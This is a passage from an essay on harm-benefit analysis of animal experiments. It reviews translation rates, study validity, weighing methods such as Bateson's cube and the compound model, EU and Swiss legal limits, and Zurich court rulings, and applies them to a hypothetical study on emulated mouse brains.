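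Reviewers also need to know how likely the promised result is, but applicants rarely tell them. Jörgensen and colleagues examined a random sample of 44 Swedish applications from 2020. Most described the benefit thoroughly, but only one mentioned its likelihood, by claiming "high translational value" and great potential to fulfil its aims. Several others simply stated that the project would produce a particular result. Jörgensen and colleagues cite a survey in which 59 per cent of the researchers questioned in Sweden believed afterwards that their research had achieved its goals. Research benefits patients much less often than that.

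### How often treatments reach patients

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) drew on 122 reviews comparing animal and human research. It followed 281 treatments for at least ten years after the first published animal study. Half reached a human study of some kind, 40 per cent reached a randomised trial and 5 per cent won regulatory approval. Regulators had approved 3 of the 15 cancer treatments and none of the 16 treatments for mental health disorders.

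Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 per cent agreement between animal and human results. This figure comes from comparing how often the two kinds of study had positive results, so it doesn't mean that 86 per cent of the treatments that worked in animals also worked in people. Among treatments with at least five animal studies, 79 per cent of the animal studies were positive, against 62 per cent of clinical studies and 50 per cent of randomised trials.

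The 5 per cent approval rate may overstate the benefit, because the treatments came from reviews about translation to humans, which scientists may write more often in fields that have had some success. It may also understate the benefit, because it leaves out indirect benefits such as a better understanding of a disease. *The 5% Problem* (2026) adds that a treatment can miss approval because it is hard to manufacture or money runs out. But when a drug fails because it doesn't work in people, the animal results were misleading.

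The newest figures cover only treatments for acute injuries. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, that tested such treatments in small animals, mostly rats and mice. A fifth of the studies led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose later history the reviewers could classify, regulators approved 3 as new drugs for the injury studied in animals. Another 29 had approval for a different condition, which doesn't show that the injury experiments were right. The hormone progesterone looked promising in rodents with brain injuries, but two trials with more than 2,000 patients in total found no benefit.

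Animals can also predict human results well on one question and poorly on another. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), part of a current dispute about why drugs fail, cites a drug-industry consortium's analysis in which positive findings in animals held in humans 43 per cent of the time and negative findings 86 per cent of the time.

### Six treatments judged with hindsight

Approval rates don't measure harm to the animals. *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions* (Pound and Nicol, 2018) assessed both harm and benefit. It used a 2007 review by Perel and colleagues, who had chosen six treatments that clearly helped or harmed patients and collected the animal studies of each. Pound and Nicol obtained 212 of the 228 studies. These 212 dated from 1967 to 2005 and used an estimated 27,149 animals.

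A panel of six animal welfare specialists graded the harm using the Directive's severity categories. To measure benefit, Pound and Nicol checked whether the animal and human results agreed and whether doctors now use the treatment. They also considered how often other scientists had cited the studies and how good the studies were. Perel and colleagues had rated the studies' quality as poor for all six treatments. Finally, Pound and Nicol applied Bateson's cube, a decision tool that combines suffering, likely benefit and the importance of the research.

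| Treatment | Studies | Did animal and human results agree? | Do doctors use it? | Harm to animals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphosphonates for osteoporosis | 16 | Yes | Yes | Mostly moderate, some severe | Only the moderate studies pass |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for stroke | 97 | Yes | Yes, for some patients | Mostly severe | Fail |
| Steroids before premature birth | 56 | Partly | Yes | Mostly moderate to severe | Fail |
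| Steroids for brain injury | 17 | No | Not routinely | Mostly severe | Fail |
| Tirilazad for stroke | 18 | No | No | Severe | Fail |
| Antifibrinolytics for bleeding | 8 | Animal results inconclusive | Yes | Mild to severe | No verdict possible |

Fewer than 7 per cent of the studies passed, but a study could fail without being useless. The studies of clot-dissolving drugs, nearly half the sample, failed because the tool rules out severe suffering even when the benefit is fairly high. A reviewer willing to accept severe suffering for an important treatment could pass many more studies. The studies that most clearly failed to yield a benefit were the 35 of tirilazad and of steroids for brain injury. Both treatments helped animals but increased the risk of death in patients.

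Pound and Nicol acknowledge several limits. The six treatments are not a random sample. Because 97 per cent of the studies didn't mention painkillers, the panel may have graded some of them too harshly, though Pound and Nicol think this unlikely. Agreement between animal and human results doesn't show that the animal studies led to the treatment. In some cases the human studies came first, and 11 of the animal studies appeared after a systematic review had established the effect in people. Their analysis was not an audit of harm-benefit analysis, which the law did not require for most of the studies. Pound and Nicol also couldn't tell whether the studies had advanced knowledge in ways unrelated to treatment, the value that Eggel and Grimm most want reviewers to count.

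### Why an invalid experiment has no benefit to weigh

An experiment is internally valid if its design lets researchers tell whether the treatment caused the difference they observed. Suppose a scientist knows which mice received a drug and scores their recovery by eye. If she hopes the drug works, she may score the treated mice too high, and the drug may seem to work when it doesn't.

Suppose a drug about to be tested on mice has a 20 per cent chance of working. A sound design might give a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the drug works and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result then raises the chance that the drug works from 20 to 80 per cent. If bias makes a useless drug look good 75 per cent of the time, a positive result raises that chance only from 20 to 21 per cent. The mice in the biased experiment suffer just as much, but the researchers learn almost nothing.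 The result may even harm patients if it persuades doctors to give them a useless drug.

Validity should therefore be a condition for approval, like compliance with the 3Rs, rather than something reviewers weigh against harm. Jörgensen and colleagues propose much the same order. Reviewers would first check the quality of the research, then its importance, and only then weigh harm against benefit. In *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments*, the joint American and European working group also holds that researchers must make up for uncertain benefits with better study design.

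But reviewers often lack the information to check validity. Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, read 1,277 applications that Swiss authorities had approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Swiss law also requires a harm-benefit analysis. They looked for seven basic safeguards against bias:

| Safeguard | Share of applications that described it |
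|---|---|
| Naming the main measurement in advance | 18.5% |
| Hiding the next animal's group from the person who assigns it | 17.6% |
| Assigning animals to groups at random | 12.6% |
| Rules for including or excluding animals | 11.4% |
| Calculating the sample size | 7.9% |
| Scoring results without knowing each animal's group | 3.2% |
| A plan for the statistical analysis | 2.4% |

Fifty-six per cent of the applications described none of the seven safeguards, although the official form explicitly asked for three of them (the main measurement, the sample size calculation and the statistical plan). Applications for more severe experiments didn't do noticeably better. Researchers may use a safeguard without describing it, and a survey by the same group suggests many do. The authorities still approved these projects without evidence that the results would be reliable.

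Newer data, mainly from published papers, show uneven progress. According to Entwistle and colleagues, a Danish comparison of papers from 2009 and 2018 found that the share reporting random assignment rose from 24 to 41 per cent. *Procedural and Methodological Quality in Preclinical Stroke Research* reports that in rat studies of stroke the share rose from 39 per cent in 2009 to 73 per cent in 2019, but that fewer than 10 per cent gave a sample size calculation in either year. Papers that mention random assignment often don't explain the method used. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* (2025) covers 297 articles, of which 66 per cent mentioned random assignment and 4 per cent described it fully.

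Many review committees would struggle to judge an experiment's design even if it were fully described. NC3Rs' *Considering research reproducibility in harm-benefit analysis* cites a survey in which 81 per cent of American committees had no statistician.

### Repeatable runs and the need for fidelity

Emulation could remove many of these weaknesses. A laboratory can start an edited and an unedited copy from the same saved state, so the edit is the only difference between them. Software can run and score the copies without anyone knowing which is which. It can also record every simulated neuron, which lets other scientists check the analysis or use old runs to answer new questions without hurting more copies. A result about the copies could be about as certain as any experimental result.

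Exact repetition is a weak check, however. If a programming error gives edited copies a stronger shock, every repetition will contain the same error. Larger samples don't solve this problem. Swissinfo's *Lab collaboration could boost reproducibility of animal experiments* describes research in which they made the results of standardised animal studies less reliable, presumably because the results were very precise but held only under one laboratory's conditions. It recommends more varied experiments in several laboratories. For emulations, this would mean emulating different mice and using independently written software.

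Whether a result also holds for a living brain depends on the emulation's fidelity. The neurons in Eon's emulated fruit fly did little more than add up their inputs over time. A model like that has no NMDA receptors, so a laboratory couldn't use it to find out how extra NR2B affects learning. That experiment would require a model with realistic receptors, in neurons that respond to them realistically.

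A more faithful emulation is more likely to produce results that apply to living animals, but it is also more likely to suffer. A laboratory that cites fidelity as evidence of benefit must therefore also count it as evidence of possible harm. Suppose reviewers estimate a 10 per cent chance that the results apply to living mice and a 10 per cent chance that the emulated mice suffer. If a better emulation raises both to 50 per cent, the expected benefit and the expected harm each increase fivefold, and the case for the experiment is no stronger.

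An emulation's usefulness and its risk of suffering don't have to rise at the same rate. An accurate model of the hippocampus alone might be quite useful and carry little risk. The worst case is an emulation whose pain circuits work but whose connections change unrealistically with experience. Its copies might suffer in an experiment that reveals nothing about living mice.

Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that the emulation is accurate in the respect the experiment depends on. If a drug is known to slow maze learning in living mice, a simulated version should slow the copies by about the same amount, without the programmers having adjusted the model to fit. The copies could learn the maze for food, so the laboratory could do much of this validation before it shocked any of them.

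### What the emulated-mouse study could yield

The emulated-mouse study would measure how much the edit changes how quickly copies of this one mouse learn to avoid a shock. The laboratory would probably name a treatment for people with failing memories as the benefit. Several steps would have to succeed before anyone received that treatment. The 5 per cent below is the overall approval rate from Ineichen and colleagues, and the other chances are invented. Each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

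| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The edit improves learning in the copies | 50% |
| The same change improves learning in living mice | 50% |
| A drug or gene therapy can produce the change in a living brain | 30% |
| The treatment gets from animal tests to approval for humans | 5% |
| Doctors prescribe it and patients use it | 80% |

Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.3 per cent. Even if every step had an 80 per cent chance, the overall chance would be only 33 per cent.

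The first step may mislead if the edit makes shocks hurt more, as extra NR2B might. The copies would then have a stronger reason to avoid shocks and might seem to be better learners when they are only in more pain. A maze with a food reward would help to distinguish better learning from greater pain. The third step may be impossible for some edits, because a programmer can alter millions of chosen connections at once and no drug can.

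A chance of 3 in 1,000 could still be worth a lot if the treatment helped millions of people. But almost any laboratory that studies learning could make the same argument, and an applicant could use it to justify nearly any harm by naming a large enough benefit. Judging by the histories of ivacaftor and ipilimumab, the study would also be one contribution among hundreds, so the applicant could not credit it with the whole benefit.

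Reviewers could judge a nearer benefit with more confidence. Suppose the laboratory plans to test the same change in 60 living mice and would cancel that experiment if the edit did nothing for the copies. Sparing those mice would count as a benefit, since the Directive recognises benefits to animals. The laboratory can't claim this benefit if it would test the living mice regardless of the result, so it should state in advance which result would make it cancel.

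The 50 copies that can't escape their shocks contribute nothing to the stated outcome. The laboratory has no benefit to set against their 100 severe subject-days unless it can name something else it would learn from them.

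## Weighing: scores, deliberation and decision tables

After grading a project's harm and estimating its yield, reviewers have to decide whether the yield justifies the harm. A mouse's pain and a patient's recovery happen to different individuals, so the mouse gets nothing in return. They also have no common unit, unlike a company's costs and income, which are both sums of money.

People often weigh things that share no unit. *When to experiment on animals* (Bateson, 1986) compares deciding whether to allow an animal experiment to buying shoes. A buyer wants good shoes at a low price and has a limit for each, but the limits depend on each other, because someone who pays more expects better shoes. Reviewers can likewise tolerate more suffering when the research matters more. They only have to rank the harms and the benefits, and decide how much harm is too much at each level of benefit.

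A ranking doesn't show where that limit should be. The Directive gives no limit, but ANZCCART's *Balancing Harm and Benefit*, the guidance for Australia and New Zealand, accepts an experiment only if the benefits "very greatly" outweigh the harm.

In *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu asks what rules you would choose if you might be reborn as either a human or a laboratory animal. Suppose an experiment would hurt 100 mice and has a 1 per cent chance of curing 1,000 people. On average it cures ten, so you are ten times as likely to be a hurt mouse as a cured person. You should accept the experiment only if the cure would be worth more than ten times as much to you as avoiding what the mice go through. A more cautious person, who wanted above all to avoid the worst life, might refuse anyway. The test makes reviewers take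 both sides seriously, but they still have to imagine how bad the experiment is for a mouse, which nobody does very well.

### Bateson's cube

Patrick Bateson studied animal behaviour and was secretary of his professional society's ethical committee. In 1980, at a meeting with antivivisection groups, he proposed weighing the amount of suffering against the importance of the research. Colleagues asked how good science alone could justify suffering, so he added a third dimension, the probability of medically important results. The three dimensions form a cube, and each project has a position in it. Reviewers should refuse projects in the cube's opaque block and may allow those in the clear part. As suffering rises, a project needs better science and a higher probability of medical benefit to stay in the clear part.

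Bateson thought that grant committees could judge the quality of the science, and that people who know a species' natural behaviour could grade its suffering as low, intermediate or high. Isolation, for example, is traumatic for a monkey that lives in groups but may suit a solitary bird of prey.

The cube is most useful for projects near its corners. *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments* describes models of this kind as useful for teaching but hard to apply to the difficult cases that committees often get. Someone has to define where intermediate suffering becomes high and where the opaque block begins, and two committees could reasonably draw the block differently. The cube also has no dimension for the number of animals, so an experiment on 10 mice can have the same position as one on 10,000.

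### Scoring systems

Another way to weigh harms and benefits is to add up scores. *Harm–benefit analysis* (Grimm, Olsson and Sandøe, 2019) describes a scoring system that the Canadian physicist David Porter published in 1992. It gives up to 5 points to each of eight items: the aim, the chance of achieving it, the species, the pain, the duration of distress, the duration of the experiment, the number of animals and the quality of their care. A lower total is better.

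Adding the points lets good scores on some items offset a terrible score on another. If one project scores 5 for pain and 1 on each of seven other items, while a second scores 2 on all eight, the totals are 12 and 16. The first project looks better, although its animals suffer the worst pain on the scale. If pain counts three times as much as the other items, the totals become 22 and 20, and the second project looks better. The result depends on the weights, which the designer chose before anyone had seen either project.

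Grimm and colleagues therefore ask who is accountable for a formula's verdict. A committee can answer for its own judgement, but the designers of a formula may have had no mandate to make moral decisions for society. An Austrian project tried to solve this by having industry, scientists, authorities and campaign groups design a formula together. Officials would have used it to decide without an ethics committee. The participants couldn't agree on the criteria or how to measure, weight and combine them. One important obstacle was the idea that one set of criteria could fit every field of research.

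David Mellor's method avoids arithmetic by grading harm with letters, from O for the least to X for the most severe. The worst effect on the animal sets the overall grade, so good housing can't offset agony. Indirect benefits, such as savings for a health service, can help to justify only grade A harm, the lowest grade above O. This is a sensible improvement, but it doesn't settle how large a direct benefit must be to justify grade X harm.

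### Open deliberation

Most committees weigh projects through discussion, usually without set criteria, rather than with a cube or a formula. Members then agree or vote. Grimm and colleagues describe the ideal as a conversation between people with different moral views who also consider what precedent they are setting. Over time, a committee's decisions should show in some detail how much harm is acceptable for which kinds of benefit. Bateson later clarified that he had meant his cube to support this kind of discussion.

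In practice, scientists often dominate committee discussions. In a study of ten committees at leading American research institutions, scientists made 50 per cent more comments each than community members. Because scientists also greatly outnumbered community members, they made nearly ten times as many comments in total. Community members were 1.7 times more likely to discuss pain and distress.

Many committees also avoid the weighing. In another study, most of the 20 Swedish committee members interviewed thought their committees discussed the wrong questions and didn't compare harm with benefit. Members can agree on technical details but probably couldn't agree on whether an experiment is worth the suffering. Half of 28 Canadian members said they did some kind of harm-benefit analysis, and only a quarter generally required the benefit to outweigh the harm.

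Detailed written scales seem to help committees agree. When researchers sent the projects of 50 American committees to a second committee for review, the two agreed strongly only about pain, the one aspect for which they had a detailed scale with examples. Grimm and colleagues recommend giving committees a fixed list of criteria and leaving the weighing to discussion.

### The working group's colour tables

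Two laboratory-animal associations, AALAS in the United States and FELASA in Europe, had already produced a method of this kind. In *Recommendations for Addressing Harm–Benefit Analysis and Implementation in Ethical Evaluation*, Laber, Newcomer and colleagues (2016) ask reviewers to fill in two tables. The harm table has 13 factors, including the species, the number of animals, the duration of the harm, the housing and the competence of the staff. For each factor, reviewers note what makes the harm better or worse and choose a colour on a scale from white to crimson. For instance, keeping dogs together in pens with outdoor access and plenty to do would be white, and keeping an animal alone in a small metabolic cage would be crimson. The benefit table has eight factors, such as the importance of the result, the quality of the design and the plans for publication.

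Laber and colleagues prefer colours to numbers because reviewers would be tempted to calculate with numbers. They also leave out green because it might suggest that some animal experiments raise no ethical concern.

Reviewers then compare the two tables. They should reject or change a project with intense harm and minimal benefit, and they can approve one with little harm and high benefit. The method has no rule for projects in between. It allows a single factor to outweigh all the others, which avoids the main fault of adding up points. But it doesn't specify when this should happen, so two committees could choose the same 21 colours and reach opposite decisions.

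### How few countries have guidance

A committee looking for official guidance on harm-benefit analysis would probably find none. In *Mission impossible accomplished?*, Hajosi and Grimm searched for such guidance in the 27 EU member states, Britain, Norway and Switzerland, up to July 2023. They found national documents in Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and France, where the document came from Gircor, an organisation that promotes animal research. Belgium had one for the Brussels region, and Austria had a legally binding catalogue of criteria. They therefore found guidance in six of the 30 countries, but may have missed a few because eight national committees didn't reply to their enquiry.

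These documents explain harm much better than they explain how to weigh it. Only the Swiss guidance clearly includes a method for deciding whether the harm is justified. It gives the interests in favour of an experiment up to four points and the strain on the animals up to three, and the interests must outweigh the strain. Research with the full four points therefore passes this test however badly the animals suffer. None of the EU member states' documents had a method for this step, although the Directive had required the analysis for about a decade.

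### The compound model

In December 2025 the same two researchers published *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out*, which builds a method called the compound model from the usable parts of this guidance. Reviewers first check the 3Rs. They then grade the outcome (what people will know afterwards) as low, intermediate or high, depending on its relevance, its impact and the chance of achieving it. They take the harm grade from the worst-off animal. The two grades determine the project's place in a twelve-cell table, and reviewers approve the project if the outcome outweighs or balances the harm. A project whose outcome only balances the harm is therefore approved, though it would clearly fail under ANZCCART's rule.

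Reviewers consider benefit only at this point, grading it as negligible, low, significant or substantial. The grade can shift the result within a cell but can't move the project to another cell. The same applies to secondary factors such as the number and species of animals. A promised cure can therefore decide a borderline case, but it can't justify a severe experiment that would teach scientists little.

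Hajosi and Grimm weigh harm against outcome because the two are causally linked. Researchers who use fewer animals than they need won't get their result, but hurting more animals doesn't make a later cure more likely. The link explains what the harm is needed for, but doesn't show that the result is worth it. Reviewers still have to grade the relevance of the outcome, and in applied research they can hardly do that without thinking about its use. Some of the expected benefit will therefore probably affect the outcome grade, where the limits on its influence don't apply. The table does have an advantage for basic research, because a scientist with an important question doesn't have to claim that the work will lead to a treatment.

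The model omits the "ethical considerations" that Article 38 mentions. Hajosi and Grimm argue that an authority may apply only the ethics already contained in the law. It would act illegally if it refused experiments that the Directive allows because it thought using animals was always wrong, or if it ignored harm that the Directive protects against because it thought only beings capable of making agreements counted morally. But the Directive leaves many moral questions open, such as how much the number of animals should matter, and reviewers have to answer them. The rule of law also seems an odd reason to omit ethical considerations, since Article 38 includes them.

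Nobody had tested the model with real committees when it appeared. Hajosi and Grimm expect the table to change with use.

### The case against weighing each project

Yoram Gutfreund, an Israeli neurobiologist who headed an animal care committee for years, wants reviewers to stop weighing the harms and benefits of individual projects. In *Harm-Benefit Analysis May Not Be the Best Approach to Ensure Minimal Harms* (2020), he argues that this practice can harm both science and animals.

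He is right that nobody can measure one project's share of an eventual treatment, because basic research helps people only when many studies are combined. But reviewers can ask what other researchers would do differently if they had the result, and the compound model's outcome grade requires little more than that.

Gutfreund also holds that scientists should be free to choose what they study, and that ethics should govern only how they study it. He compares a committee that ranks research aims to a government official who decides which historical research is patriotic enough to fund. But a historian can usually work without hurting anyone, whereas the scientist is asking for permission to cause animals pain. If the committee refuses an experiment, the scientist is still free to study the question in another way.

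He is more convincing when he warns that committees will reward benefits that are popular with the public. Research on a well-known disease will look more valuable than research on an obscure protein, even if the protein turns out to matter more. This is a good reason for committees to grade knowledge separately from its uses, but not a reason to stop asking whether the knowledge is worth the harm.

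Committees reviewing animal experiments rarely know exactly how little harm would still answer a question, and Gutfreund thinks that talk of great benefits makes them more lenient when they are unsure. Suppose researchers could test a drug either in animals with the full disease, including severe symptoms, or in animals with a milder form that would be enough to show whether the drug might work. Refinement favours the milder form. But relieving severe symptoms would be more impressive, so a committee that gives credit for benefit might allow the severe form.

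The committee should apply the 3Rs first. If the milder version of the experiment answers the question, the committee doesn't reach the weighing stage. If the researchers need to know what the drug does to severe symptoms, the milder version won't answer their question, and the committee has to ask whether the extra knowledge is worth the extra suffering. Gutfreund's approach would stop it from asking. His worry about leniency is still plausible, but chairs could reduce the risk by closing the discussion of the 3Rs before anyone mentions benefit.

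He also expects the analysis to push researchers towards projects with obvious medical uses, which he says are more often harmful. He cites his experience but gives no figures. Severe uses in the European Union and Norway fell by about 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while the Directive required the analysis. Many other things affect that number, so it is only weak evidence against his prediction.

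Gutfreund would replace the weighing with two rules. First, research on animals must have some benefit for society. Committees would mostly presume this for scientists at accredited institutions who intend to publish, though they would still check the quality of the work. Second, the harm must be minimal and scientifically justified. To exclude pointless studies, he extends the principle of replacement to the research question, which must rest on established theory. His example is a scientist who wants to play loud classical music to mice for 12 hours a day and examine their brains after three weeks. Without a theory that predicts an effect of classical music in particular, the scientist would have to ask something more basic, such as whether noise affects how mice forage.

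These rules would stop badly founded research, but not trivial research. The American trainee's comparison in rats of two sutures already known to work would probably pass, because its theoretical basis is sound and it requires little pain. The rules would also allow extreme suffering whenever a well-founded question required it. In the music example, the committee tells a scientist to change the question, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom Gutfreund set out to protect.

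### Overrated benefit and underrated harm

Savulescu accepts weighing harms against benefits but warns that "a great fudge can loom large" when people do it, because they overestimate the benefit to humans or underestimate the harm to animals. Applicants have a motive to do both, and they write the description that reviewers rely on. Reviewers also count benefits that are several uncertain steps away, but seldom count equally remote harms, such as a misleading result that leads other laboratories to run further painful experiments.

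The available tools make benefit easier to exaggerate than harm. A reviewer who doubts a severity grade can compare the procedure with the examples in Annex VIII, but no such list exists for benefit. *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* suggests creating one. The examples could come from past projects with known results, which would show reviewers how rarely those projects produced a "substantial" benefit.

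### The verdict on the emulated-mouse study

A committee using either Bateson's cube or the compound model would refuse the emulated-mouse study as submitted, on the following assumptions. The copies suffer as living mice would, and 50 of them can't escape the shocks, so the harm is severe. The laboratory has validated its emulation and designed the study well, so the quality of the research is high. The outcome is intermediate, because the result will be reliable but will concern only one mouse. The likelihood of a medical benefit is low, at the 0.3 per cent estimated earlier.

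The verdict also depends on where each method draws its limits. For the cube, assume that the opaque block includes all severe suffering, as well as moderate suffering unless the research is good and a medical benefit is likely. Mild suffering is acceptable if the research is good. The compound model's table shades gradually from green to red, so the sharp verdicts below are assumptions too:

| Harm | Low outcome | Intermediate outcome | High outcome |
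|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Borderline | Approve | Approve |
| Mild | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Moderate | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Severe | Refuse | Refuse | Borderline |

The laboratory could resubmit the study without the 50 copies. The harm to the other 350 would be mild if they quickly learn to avoid the shocks, or moderate if the edit makes their distress last. The two methods then give these results:

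| Version of the study | Harm | Bateson's cube | Compound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 copies | Severe | Refuse | Refuse |
| 350 copies, lasting distress | Moderate | Refuse | Approve |
| 350 copies, brief distress | Mild | Approve | Approve |

The harm grade determines the verdict on the full study. The study would fail the cube even if its medical benefit were certain, and a better benefit grade couldn't change its cell in the compound model. But reviewers shouldn't need either method to refuse it. It already fails the 3Rs because the 50 copies add nothing to the stated outcome.

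The version with moderate harm fails under the cube because a treatment is unlikely, but passes under the compound model because the knowledge is worth having. Under Article 38, the outcome must justify the harm, but the benefit only has to be possible, so the compound model is closer to the law here. An authority could approve this version, provided that a maze with a food reward wouldn't answer the same question.

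The disagreement can also go the other way. A safety test on a batch of vaccine may cause moderate suffering and add almost nothing to science, but its benefit is nearly certain. The test would pass under the cube, but it would fail under the compound model if reviewers graded the outcome as low. They could avoid that result only by counting the test's usefulness as part of its relevance.

For the 350 copies, the compound model's result depends on the outcome grade. If reviewers doubted that the emulation learns like a living mouse, they would grade the outcome as low and refuse the study even if the harm were mild. A laboratory that rated its outcome one grade too high and its harm one grade too low could turn a refusal of the full study into a clear approval.

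The compound model also lists genetic modification among the secondary factors, which can't change the harm grade. But if an edit to an emulated mind prolongs distress, it changes what each copy feels, so reviewers should include that effect in the severity grade rather than treat it as secondary.

Neither the cube nor the compound model works well for very large numbers of subjects. If the laboratory tested 10,000 edits on 350 copies each, the verdict under the cube would not change, and the compound model could adjust it only within the cell. Committees that deliberate freely or use Laber and colleagues' tables could refuse the larger project because of its size alone. Porter's scoring system also counts the number of animals, but that number can add at most 5 points. For emulations, the compound model would need a rule that moves a project to a worse cell once its subject-days pass a set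 total.

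## Limits that no ordinary benefit can override

Bateson's cube and the compound model both contain limits that a large benefit can't override, but these bind only committees that choose to use those models. The Directive's limits on the worst suffering and the use of primates apply to every project, and a competent authority can't waive them for a promising one. A member state can lift them temporarily, but it then has to justify this to the European Commission.

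### The upper limit on suffering

Article 15(2) forbids procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last a long time and "cannot be ameliorated". *From Unpleasant to Unbearable* (Olsson, Nicol and colleagues) reports that Denmark was the first country to make such a limit law. The European Union adopted it later, and it has had little influence in North America. *Compensation and Limits on Harm in Animal Research* (Earl, 2022) reports that American researchers use tens of thousands of animals a year in studies that leave pain untreated for some period, and that at least some of these animals suffer severely for a long time.

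The limit is much narrower than the severe category. Pain that is intense but brief, or moderate and long-lasting, makes a procedure severe without crossing the limit. Even intense, long-lasting pain is allowed if something can relieve it. This is presumably why laboratories can lawfully carry out the many severe uses they report each year.

The Directive doesn't define "long-lasting" here either. While lawmakers were negotiating the text, the European Parliament's *Parliamentary question* (2009) asked the European Commission whether researchers would have to keep severe suffering to "a few minutes at most", and asked for an example of a procedure that would cross the limit. The final text doesn't specify a duration or give an example.

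The words "cannot be ameliorated" are also ambiguous. In a study of chronic pain, a painkiller might work but ruin the results. If "cannot" refers to what drugs can do, the limit doesn't apply, because the pain could be relieved, and so it doesn't protect animals whose pain researchers deliberately leave untreated. It makes more sense to ask whether staff can relieve the pain within the experiment as designed.

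### Monkeys and great apes

Under Article 8, the European Union allows experiments on primates only if no other kind of animal would do. Applied research and drug development must also aim at a debilitating or potentially life-threatening condition in humans. The article defines a debilitating condition broadly, as any reduction in a person's normal physical or psychological ability to function, so a stiff knee might qualify. Basic research doesn't have to name a condition, but the article bans it on certain endangered primates.

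For great apes, such as chimpanzees and gorillas, Article 8 forbids all procedures. The only way round this is Article 55, in the European Union's *Chapter VI Final Provisions*, which lets a member state lift three of the Directive's limits through a provisional measure:

| Limit | When a member state may lift it |
|---|---|
| Applied research on primates must concern a debilitating or life-threatening condition | It has scientific grounds for believing that the use is essential for human health, and no other species would do |
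| No procedures on great apes | Action is essential to preserve the species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human condition, and neither another species nor an alternative method would do |
| No severe, lasting suffering that cannot be relieved | It has "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons" |

The state must immediately inform the European Commission and every other member state, giving its reasons and evidence. Within 30 days, the Commission must refer the matter to a committee of member-state representatives. The Commission then either authorises the measure for a fixed period or requires the state to revoke it. Article 55 sets no deadline for that decision, and the state can allow experiments to begin before it is made.

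A European Parliament summary describes the clauses as a provision for possible future situations. There is no well-known case of a state using them, so it is hard to tell how strict the review would be.

### Two refusals in Zurich

Swiss courts have restricted primate research by limiting what researchers may count as a benefit, rather than by declaring any amount of suffering unacceptable. On 7 October 2009, two judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) ended the dispute that had stopped Kevan Martin's work on macaques.

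The Bundesgericht's *BGE 135 II 405* (2009) concerned a proposed experiment on how the visual system learns. Researchers would have fitted four rhesus monkeys with a head holder and a chamber for electrodes. After 3 to 12 months of training, each monkey would have spent a year being tested in sessions of up to four hours, with its head fixed in place. It would have pulled a lever to show whether one line on a screen lay to the left or right of another, and received drops of diluted fruit juice for correct answers. To keep the monkeys motivated, the researchers would have limited their access to water on test days. The researchers would have killed the monkeys at the end of the experiment.

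According to the lower-court text on Omnilex, the canton's animal experimentation committee voted five to four, with two abstentions, to recommend refusing the experiment. The veterinary office approved it anyway. The committee appealed, the cantonal health department revoked the permit, and the researchers then lost in two courts.

They had argued that basic research is valuable enough in itself, so nobody should ask about its later use. The Bundesgericht replied that research would then always outweigh animal protection, although the Swiss constitution ranks the two equally, and that a permit system would be pointless. Two experts who supported the experiment thought it would yield worthwhile knowledge, but its use for stroke patients was extremely uncertain. The authorities had put the harm in the highest of the four Swiss grades.

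The court acknowledged that a fairly low benefit and a high harm did not settle the case, because neither was quantified. It based its decision on two further considerations. Rhesus monkeys are genetically close to humans and have similar senses, and under Swiss law an animal's suffering counts for more the closer the animal is to humans. The constitution also protects the "dignity of creatures". The court held that this dignity differs from human dignity but requires people to think about animals in some respects as they would about humans.

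The judgment is rather vague about dignity. The committee's president told Swissinfo that using rewards to make a monkey perform a task harmed its dignity. If that is right, dignity could rule out experiments that cause no pain, including an emulation study in which the programmers had switched pain off. The criterion of closeness to humans is easier to apply, but it would do little to protect an emulated mouse.

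The other case, the Bundesgericht's *Urteil vom 7. Oktober 2009* (2009), concerned an experiment comparing brain circuits in 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 rhesus monkeys. Only the use of monkeys was in dispute. The researchers hoped for a first comprehensive theory of the neocortex, the most recently evolved part of the cortex, but conceded that this would take a very long time and many more experiments. The court therefore graded the expected knowledge as low. It counted only what this experiment would reveal, because otherwise reviewers would weigh the results of many experiments against the suffering in one.

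That rule is sound because it stops 50 applications from each claiming the same treatment as a benefit. But Scientific American's *Swiss Primate Legislation Could End Some Brain Research* reported that many scientists saw the earlier lower-court ruling as effectively a ban on basic research, since it seemed to require results within a permit's three years. Understanding Animal Research's *Loose laws and bad judgements* (2009) argued that long-term benefits must count too.

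Primate research continued, however. The University of Zurich's *Primate research* describes a centre that three Swiss institutions founded in 2012 to support it. Severe experiments on other animals also continue. According to BLV's *Tierversuchsstatistik 2024* (2025), about 5 per cent of animal uses in Switzerland in 2024 were in the highest severity grade, and the number of these uses rose by 990 from 2023.

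The next ruling of this kind came in November 2022. *Swiss Court Prohibits Zebra Finch Experiment* (Stoykova and Lüthi, 2024) describes a plan to operate on the brains of more than 100 zebra finches, attach the birds to cables for hours and study how they produce song. Zurich's administrative court refused to allow it because any clinical benefit was distant and depended on later experiments. ETH Zurich, one of the universities involved, accepted the decision (Walser, 2023, *Zebrafinken müssen keine tagelangen Experimente über sich ergehen lassen*).

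In passages translated in the University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?*, the court still allowed reviewers to count a later clinical use as a benefit if the researchers could support it scientifically, and to give it more weight the more concrete it was. The researchers bear the burden of proof. When committee members plausibly suggested that wireless equipment would be easier on the birds, the researchers had to show that it wouldn't work.

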